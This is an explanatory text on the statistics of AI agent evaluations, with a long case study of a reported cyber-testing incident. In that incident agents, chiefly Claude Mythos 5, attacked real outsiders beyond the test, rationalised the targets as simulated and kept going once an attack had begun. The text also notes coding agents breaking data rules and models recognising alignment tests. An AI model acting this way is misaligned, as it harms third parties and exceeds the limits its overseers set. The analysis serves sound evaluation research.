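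An evaluator may also want to save money by running only some of a benchmark's tasks. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, used published results to check how often a partial run would have led to the same decision between two agents as the full benchmark. Huang allowed at most 5% wrong decisions in either direction, required the chosen tasks to cover every task group, and let at most 25% of comparisons end without a decision. By this standard, 15% of the tasks were enough for AppWorld, 25% for τ-bench and 90% for SWE-bench Verified, but even 95% was too few for SWE-bench Lite. These figures apply when any lead counts as a win. SWE-bench Lite needed fewer tasks when an agent had to lead by 5 or 10 points. If each agent attempted each task only once, the full benchmark's decision is partly luck, so a partial run can agree with it and still be wrong.

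*DeltaSelect* (2026) saves money in a similar way, by comparing a baseline agent and a modified version on a fixed selection of tasks. Its score is meant only for that comparison, not as a measure of general software-engineering ability.

### Many short runs or a few long ones

The two-term formula also works for the rate of a behaviour on one task, with runs in place of tasks and opportunities in place of runs. The first term is the between-run variance divided by the number of runs, and the second is the within-run variance divided by the total number of opportunities. Longer runs therefore reduce only the second term.

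Suppose an agent repeats 25% of its failed calls and the intraclass correlation between calls in the same run is 0.1. Sixty failed calls from a single run then give a standard error of about 15 percentage points, while sixty from twenty runs, with three in each, give about 6. The last two columns of the table show what is needed to estimate the rate to within 10 points at 95% confidence.

| Failed calls per run | Standard error from 60 calls | Runs needed for ±10 points | Failed calls in those runs |
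|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 points | 72 | 72 |
| 3 | 6.1 points | 29 | 87 |
| 10 | 7.7 points | 14 | 140 |
| 60 | 14.7 points | 9 | 540 |

A run with three failed calls is nearly useless alone, with a standard error of 27 percentage points, but 29 such runs are more informative than six runs with sixty failed calls each. Short runs also lose less information to serial dependence. If the lag-one correlation is 0.5 and the runs don't otherwise differ, sixty calls in one run give about as much information as 20 independent calls, while sixty calls spread over twenty runs of three give about as much as 33.

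Very short runs can still be wasteful, because each one has to start the environment and read the instructions again. If starting a run costs *c* times as much as producing one more opportunity, the most economical number of opportunities per run is

√(*c* × (1 − *r*) / *r*)

With *r* = 0.1, this gives six opportunities per run when *c* is 4 and about 13 when *c* is 20. An evaluator who doesn't yet know *r* can estimate it roughly from about ten runs, then use that estimate to plan the rest.

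Runs that the evaluator cuts short show only how the agent behaves early on. Twenty runs that end after the third failed call can give a good estimate of how the agent reacts to its first three failures, but not to its fortieth, when its context may be full of error messages. If the claim covers whole runs, some runs have to continue until the agent stops by itself. The evaluator can then check whether the rate in those runs changes after the point where the shorter runs ended.

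A limit can also stop runs that would have succeeded. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) tests agents as scientists in simulated laboratories, where most tasks charge for experiments and set a budget. Eight failed runs of Claude Opus 5.5 had used at least 90% of their budget. When the evaluators reran those tasks with twice the budget, two of the eight passed, scoring 95 and 96 instead of 0. Three of the six that failed again used less than 70% of the larger budget, so a lack of money probably didn't cause those failures. The two passes don't prove that the original budget was too small, because a second attempt sometimes succeeds by luck. To separate the two explanations, the evaluators would also have had to rerun the eight tasks with the original budget.

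### Planning for rare behaviour

The rule of three also works for planning. To show at 95% confidence that a rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs about 300 independent opportunities without an event. The formula in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives exactly 299. At 90% confidence, the level *SignalCount* (2026) uses when estimating how many records in a collection match a rare description, the number falls to 230.

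An evaluation with exactly 299 opportunities will often fail to show that an agent's rate is under the 1% limit, even when it is. An agent with a true rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 opportunities without an event. For an 80% chance, its true rate would have to be below about 0.075%. A larger sample can show that the rate is under the limit even if a few events occur.

Estimating the rate of a rare behaviour takes far more data than bounding it. The relative standard error of a rate *p* estimated from *N* independent runs is √((1 − *p*)/(*Np*)). *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses this formula to show that when the rate is one in a billion, a standard error of 10% of the rate takes about 10<sup>11</sup> runs. The same precision takes 9,900 runs at a rate of 1% and 300 at a rate of 25%.

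Small evaluations can easily miss behaviour that matters. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. In 10 of 312 runs, the agent's program broke the task's rules on using data, and those ten included the seven highest-scoring runs. At that average rate, three runs would have a 9% chance of including at least one violation, and 52 runs would have an 82% chance.

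### Fixing the number of runs before looking

If an evaluator keeps adding runs until the result looks convincing, the usual error rates no longer apply. Suppose two agents are equally good, and the evaluator tests for a difference five times, at equal intervals over the planned runs, stopping at the first *p* below 0.05. The chance of a false positive is then 14% instead of 5%, and with ten tests it is 19%. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated a more extreme case, in which survey respondents chose at random and the analyst ran a test after every ten respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th. The false positive rate rose far above 5% with ordinary tests but stayed below 5% with *anytime-valid* tests, which allow the analyst to test any number of times.

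Stopping as soon as a behaviour appears also distorts its measured rate, for the same reason as in the retry example, where every run ended at its first success.

The simplest way to avoid selecting data based on the results is to decide on the number of runs, the main measure and the rules for excluding runs before seeing any results. Krishnamachari suggests at least ten independent runs per configuration and calls 30 comfortable. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also warns against publishing only the best of several runs, which is another form of this selection.

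*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) recommends *group sequential testing*, a method from clinical trials, for evaluators who want to be able to stop early. The evaluator fixes the number of interim tests in advance and uses a stricter threshold for each. With five tests, a threshold of about 0.016 at every test keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. On a leaderboard of 206 models that work with images and text, stopping once the margin of error reached 2.5 points saved 80% of the evaluation cost. The method assumes independent observations and batches large enough for their averages to roughly follow a bell curve. The paper used batches of 100, and the method would not work with three or four runs at a time.

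Another approach is to stop when the estimate is precise enough, whichever agent is ahead. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops sampling when a Bayesian credible interval is narrower than a width chosen beforehand. In nine tests, each with about 200 questions and ten planned answers per question, it would have cut the number of answers by 57% to 97%. The resulting scores differed from those based on all the planned answers by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. The tests used exam questions and writing tasks, so the reduction may be different for agents.

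A precision rule can end testing too early when events are rare, because intervals are narrowest near 0% and 100%. If the evaluator stops when the Wilson interval is less than 25 points wide, twelve opportunities without an event are enough, but a rate near 50% requires 58 opportunities. An agent with a true rate of 10% has a 28% chance of showing no event in twelve opportunities, and a reader might conclude that it never shows the behaviour. Pilditch's tool therefore treats the interval as five times wider when the estimated rate is below 1%.

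### When a few runs are enough

Detecting a large difference between agents doesn't take many runs. The score from one sweep of 500 independent tasks has a standard deviation of at most 2.2 points, so the difference between two single sweeps has a standard error of at most 3.2 points. A 10-point gap is more than three times that, so one sweep per agent can be enough, provided both agents ran under the same conditions, including resource limits. Anthropic's engineers moved a score by 6 points by changing only those limits.

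Detecting a small difference between agents on a single task takes many runs, because there are no other tasks to average over. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six agent-model pairings 52 times each. The score was the probability that the finished program ranks a delayed flight above a punctual one. Among the runs that followed the rules, a typical pairing's scores had a standard deviation of 0.0107, which is larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. Comparing two agents on the same model with three runs each would have put the weaker agent ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

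| Question | Observed difference | Runs needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Does a larger model help? | 0.0091 | 21 |
| Do two agents differ on the larger model? | 0.0067 | 39 |
| Do two agents differ on the smaller model? | 0.0039 | 113 |

These numbers come from nearly the same formula as the power table. They are probably too low for a new study, because the two agent comparisons use the widest gap found on each model, and the widest of several gaps tends to be partly due to chance. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka advise choosing the number of runs based on the smallest difference that would change a decision.

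Other questions about the same task needed very few runs. In the 312 runs of the six pairings, every program that followed the rules beat the starting program, so any one of those programs would have shown an improvement. The pairings' averages were 0.021 to 0.031 above the starting program's score. A few runs are also enough when the aim is to get a good program rather than to rank agents. Keeping the best of three attempts, after rejecting any that broke the rules, raised the median score by 0.0081.

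The cost of a run can vary more than twentyfold between agents on the same model. At list prices, the flight-delay task cost $0.08 per run with one agent and $1.86 with another, so 113 runs would cost about $9 or $210. Pilditch notes that single tasks in some agent benchmarks use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens. At $200 a run, 113 runs for each of two agents would cost about $45,000. Bjarnason and colleagues' runs averaged about 426,000 tokens, so the 36 sweeps per agent needed to detect a 1-point difference would use about 15 billion tokens for two agents.

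An evaluator who can't make enough runs can use the same formula to calculate the smallest difference the study could detect, and state it in advance. With three runs per agent on one task, a study has 80% power only for differences of at least 2.3 standard deviations, or somewhat more if the standard deviation must be estimated from the same six runs. A result of "no significant difference" from such a study does not rule out a difference of one or two standard deviations, which is larger than any difference between agents on the flight-delay task.

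## Judging a claim that rests on one run

Readers of an evaluation often have only one log and a one-sentence claim about it. The run may have cost too much to repeat, or it may record an unplanned incident. A single log can settle some claims but provide almost no evidence for others.

### Six kinds of claim

The examples in this table use the six invented runs with failed calls. The agent repeated one of its two failed calls in run A, neither of the two in run B and both in run D. The 30-run comparison is also invented.

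| Claim | What it needs | Sound wording | Unsound wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| It happened | A complete log and a counting rule | "In run D the agent repeated both of its failed calls." | "The agent always repeats failed calls." |
| It can happen | One confirmed event, with the conditions stated | "On this task the agent can repeat a failed call." | "The agent tends to repeat failed calls." |
| "Never" is false | One confirmed event within the scope of the "never" | "It is false that this agent never repeats a failed call." | "The agent regularly repeats failed calls." |
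| It happens often | Many opportunities, spread over several runs | "In six runs the agent repeated 20 of 80 failed calls." | "The agent repeats half of its failed calls" (from run A) |
| This agent does it more than that one | Repeated runs of both agents on the same tasks | "Over 30 runs each, agent 1's rate was 12 points higher (95% interval 3 to 21)." | "Agent 1 repeated two of two and agent 2 none of two, so agent 1 is worse." |
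| This run differed in character from that one | Enough opportunities in each run to rule out chance | "B and D differed, but chance would produce such a contrast one time in three." | "The agent was careful in B and stuck in a loop in D." |

One confirmed event shows that a behaviour can happen and refutes the claim that it never does. Disputes about these conclusions are mostly about the event itself, such as whether a grader misread the log, but they can also be about scope. For example, an event in a test with safety filters switched off refutes "this model never does this", but not "the released product never does this" if the product has the filters.

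A single occurrence is weak evidence of how often a behaviour occurs. If an evaluator plans one run and the behaviour occurs in it, the exact 95% interval for the share of runs in which it occurs is 2.5% to 100%. Even the lower limit is valid only if the evaluator would have reported the run whether or not the behaviour occurred. If someone searched thousands of logs for an example, finding one shows only that the rate is above zero.

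A single long run can sometimes show that it was unlike the agent's usual runs. Suppose an agent normally repeats 25% of failed calls, but in one run out of twenty it gets stuck and repeats 90%. Two repeats out of two, as in run D, are about 13 times as likely in a stuck run (81%) as in an ordinary one (6.25%). But ordinary runs are 19 times as common, so the chance that run D was stuck is only 41%. Ten repeats out of ten would make it almost certain that the run was stuck, if the calls in an ordinary run were independent. If one repeat makes the next more likely, as in the earlier example of serial dependence, ordinary runs also produce streaks, and that chance drops to about five in six.

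### Nine runs out of 43

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested seven models on hacking exercises in which an agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. According to its *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs acted against real people and organisations outside the test. The institute catalogued 19 such actions and found no resulting harm.

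Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model did so in nine out of 43 runs. The last column of the table shows exact 95% intervals for the share of runs affected.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions | Share of runs | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
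| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

These runs show that the behaviour can happen. UK AISI describes it as "possible, sustained, and new", and adds that it "cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is in different contexts". The overall figure of 10 runs in 122, or 8%, is not the rate for any particular model, and it would have been different if the institute had divided the runs differently among the models. The zero for the other five models is weak evidence about any one of them, because they averaged about nine runs each and zero events in nine runs is compatible with a rate as high as 34%.

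Counting actions makes the contrast between the two models look stronger than counting runs does. If all 78 of their runs were equally likely to go wrong, the chance that Mythos 5 would account for at least nine of the ten affected runs is about one in 58. If we treat the 19 actions as independent, the chance that it would account for at least 17 of them is one in 630. But the institute found that the actions clustered and that most came from a single sustained line of activity, so the calculation based on runs is closer to the truth.

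Even the runs were not fully independent, because later agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left behind. The main line of activity also appears to have extended over more than one run. Each of the nine Mythos 5 runs contained at least one of its 17 actions, so no single run can have contained more than nine, which is less than half of the 19.

Conditions also differed between the 43 runs. The institute used two simulated networks, and some prompts wrongly ruled out the intended solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the prohibited route in seven of ten runs with such a prompt. These are not the ten runs with unsanctioned actions. The faulty prompts don't explain every case, because some agents also went beyond the test when they had correct instructions. When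 the institute discovered the problem on 28 July, it stopped every run still in progress, and some of those agents might have gone beyond the test later.

The interval of 10% to 36% does not account for any of this. If dependence between runs halved the effective number of runs, the Wilson interval would widen from 11%–35% to 9%–42%. A sound summary is that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, under a mixture of conditions unlike those of ordinary use. Saying that "Mythos 5 attacks outsiders a fifth of the time" drops the conditions and wrongly treats a rough estimate as a settled rate.

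### How replay gets a rate from one transcript

In *replay*, or resampling, an analyst restores an agent's context up to a saved point in an earlier run, lets the model continue from there many times, and counts how often the behaviour follows. This works because the context contains all the information the model has about the run. The environment is harder to restore, so researchers often use a second model to generate plausible results for the agent's tool calls.

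Anthropic replayed the most serious of the nine runs. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The precision of the 83% depends on the number of replays. An attack in 25 of 30 replays would give an exact 95% confidence interval of 65% to 94%, and 83 of 100 would give 74% to 90%.

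The rate also depends on where in the transcript a replay starts and on what the researchers change. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that adding an explicit warning about harm to real people before the attack began reduced the rate from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped unprompted in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when researchers inserted explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers. All these rates come from one transcript, and each applies only to its own starting point and wording.

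The institute's own replications, reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), restarted the run just before the attack, from a summary of the agent's work so far. Agents on long tasks routinely write such summaries to free up space in their context. The original summary described real people in terms that suggested a simulation, so the researchers made it more neutral. They then added up to 16 clarifications, each suggesting or stating that the target was a real outsider or that the agent was on the real internet.

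The researchers tested nine levels of clarification with 25 simulated continuations at each, or 225 per model. With all 16 clarifications in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 continuations (exact interval 86% to 100%). When the summary also contained a section instructing it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25, or 12% (interval 3% to 31%). Across ten models and all nine levels, 42% of continuations counted as attacks. That average depends on which models and levels the researchers chose, so it isn't the rate for any one agent in any one situation.

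### Why 83% and 21% can both be right

A replay rate is conditional on reaching the saved point. For one route to an attack, the two kinds of rate are related as follows:

share of runs with an attack = share that reach such a point × share that attack from there

If a quarter of runs reached a point like the one Anthropic chose and 83% of those continued to an attack, 21% of all runs would contain an attack. If only one run in twenty reached such a point, the share would be 4%. We can't tell from the replays which figure is closer to the true rate, because every replay starts at that point. The 9/43 figure doesn't estimate the rate of this attack either, because the nine runs include other kinds of unsanctioned action.

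Choosing a run because it contained an attack also tends to raise the replay rate. Suppose that half of the runs that reach a certain decision have a 90% chance of an attack and the other half have a 10% chance, so the average is 50%. An analyst who picks a run that ended in an attack will get one of the first kind nine times out of ten, so on average 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82% of the replays will contain an attack. To estimate the 50% average, the analyst would have to replay runs that reached the decision, whether or not an attack followed.

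More replays from the same point make the estimate for that point more precise but do little to support claims about other points. In a September 2026 study of four earlier incidents, Anthropic notes that extra samples from the same actions would add little precision, because repeated draws from one action are highly correlated. Intraclass correlation similarly limits how much precision extra transitions add within a long run.

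Replay is better suited to questions about causes and comparisons. Every version starts from the same history, so a difference in the results comes from the edit, the model or chance. In the September study, Anthropic's researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope. It stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its context, and it stopped in 40% when they inserted the same reminder three turns earlier. The researchers call this a momentum effect. It is also a reason for caution, because an agent that continues a log full of earlier misconduct may behave worse than it would from a fresh start. If another model continues Mythos 5's log, the replay tests it in a situation it might never have got into by itself.

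To test how far the behaviour extends, Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models on 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to carry out a complete attack on an outsider in 60% of 500 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and the other four models in 1% or less. If all 500 runs were independent, the margin of error for Mythos 5 would be about 4 points. If the scenario completely determined the outcome, the 500 runs would provide only as much information as 100 independent runs, and the margin would be about 10 points. Either way, the evidence that Mythos 5 attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in such scenarios is far stronger than the comparison of nine runs with one.

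The 60% is still conditional on the agent having seen a summary of failed attempts at the task, since every scenario began with one. These rates also depend on how much of the attack an agent must attempt for its run to count. Opus 4.8 took an earlier unsanctioned step in 27% of its runs but attempted the complete attack in 8%. It also ran out of context before reaching the turn limit in 153 of 200 runs, so its rates might have been higher in longer runs.

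Claude Opus 5.5 never attempted the complete attack in 300 runs, which would put its rate below about 1% if the runs were independent. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that newer Anthropic models raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in 2% of runs. The researchers can't say how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test.

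### The case for reading single transcripts closely

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) argues that we need to understand "if, when, why, and how" models take unintended actions. A rate measures only how often they do. An agent that repeats 12 of 60 failed calls has a rate of 20% whether the repeats are scattered through the run or all come after the 48th failure. In the second case, something probably changed late in the run, and someone reading the log in order could see when.

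In Anthropic's September study, researchers paused a Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model had committed to a harmful plan, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. That share then fell to about 15% and later to almost zero, before rising again near the end of the run. An average over the whole run would hide these changes.

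Reading also shows when a statistical summary rests on false assumptions. By combining automated scans with expert reading, the institute learned three things that the figure 9/43 could not show: later agents had used what earlier ones left behind, some prompts were faulty, and most of the 19 actions belonged together.

Reading a transcript can suggest a hypothesis, but the same transcript can't also test it. A long transcript contains hundreds of details that could explain how the run ended, and a single outcome isn't enough to tell which of them did. An analyst who notices that the agent repeated calls only after timeouts should write this down as a counting rule, then apply it to logs that nobody has read yet.

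In July, Anthropic reported, mainly from reading transcripts, that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation, as its written reasoning often stated. Anthropic revised this conclusion after researchers tested it by editing one of the Mythos 5 transcripts just before the model committed to its plan. When they added evidence that the system was real, the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside the test in about 45% of replays, as before. It abandoned that route only when a line in the context stated unambiguously that the target was on the public internet. Anthropic now thinks the reasoning was biased towards conclusions that allowed the model to continue.

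Replays can also show that a reassuring log was unusual. In another of the incidents, an internal research model recognised the name of a real company and stopped its attack. When researchers replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. Someone who read only the original log might wrongly conclude that the model stops when it realises its target is real.

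The model could still be likely to stop in a long run. If each further block of ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 400 actions 90% of the time. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth and cannot tell from replays of only ten actions.

### How striking runs get chosen

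Most transcripts are published because something remarkable happened in them, so they show that a behaviour is possible but are a poor guide to how typical it is. Repeats of the same task will usually look less remarkable because of regression to the mean.

The institute reviewed all 122 runs, so it did not pick the nine from a larger number of Mythos 5 runs in that evaluation. But the evaluation came to public attention because of the incident. Suppose evaluators had carried out twenty similar evaluations of 43 runs each, all with a true rate of 10%. The chance that at least one showed nine or more affected runs would be 39%. If only that one appeared in the news, readers would think the rate was about twice as high as it was. Checking for this requires results from the evaluations that did not make the news. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports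 that the institute had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts for similar behaviour.

A useful denominator for the rate at which Claude attacks outsiders when it can would count the runs in which an agent had a hacking task and open internet access. A huge search does not automatically provide that count. For its September study, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access and had Claude review those. It found no cases as severe as the four incidents it already knew about, which involved seven runs. Dividing seven by 481 million would not give the rate, because most of those transcripts gave Claude no opportunity to attack outsiders. Seven is also a minimum, because searches can miss cases. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the runs that contained the fourth incident.

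Choosing which excerpts to quote adds another round of selection. Järviniemi and colleagues label several of their excerpts as cherry-picked for clarity from a few random examples. For their list of the invalid arguments Mythos 5 used to justify treating a real person as simulated, they drew examples at random from the flagged answers. Random excerpts better represent a typical flagged answer, but chosen ones explain the category more clearly, so either kind is acceptable if it is labelled.

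Sometimes the selection is part of the research design. In a summer 2026 post on misconduct by agents, Anthropic describes what its researchers found when they actively looked for substantial misalignment. Such a search is a good way to discover failures, but the share of searches that succeed would depend on the searchers' skill as well as the models' behaviour.

### A checklist for claims about runs

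Anyone who writes or reads a claim about an agent's behaviour can check it against these points:

- Identify which of the six kinds of claim it is, and name the agent, task and conditions it covers.
- Give the number of runs for each agent, how the analyst chose them, and whether anyone would have reported them if nothing had happened.
- List the events and opportunities in each run, with the rule for counting them.
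- Give the length of each run and mark the ones that a limit or a person cut off.
- List every excluded run with the reason, and note whether the analyst set the rule before seeing the results.
- Report both the pooled rate and the mean of the run rates. For serious harm, add the share of runs with at least one event.
- Name the interval method and the unit it treats as independent, such as an action, a run or a task.
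- For replays, add the starting point, the reason for choosing it, any edits to the log and the number of replays.
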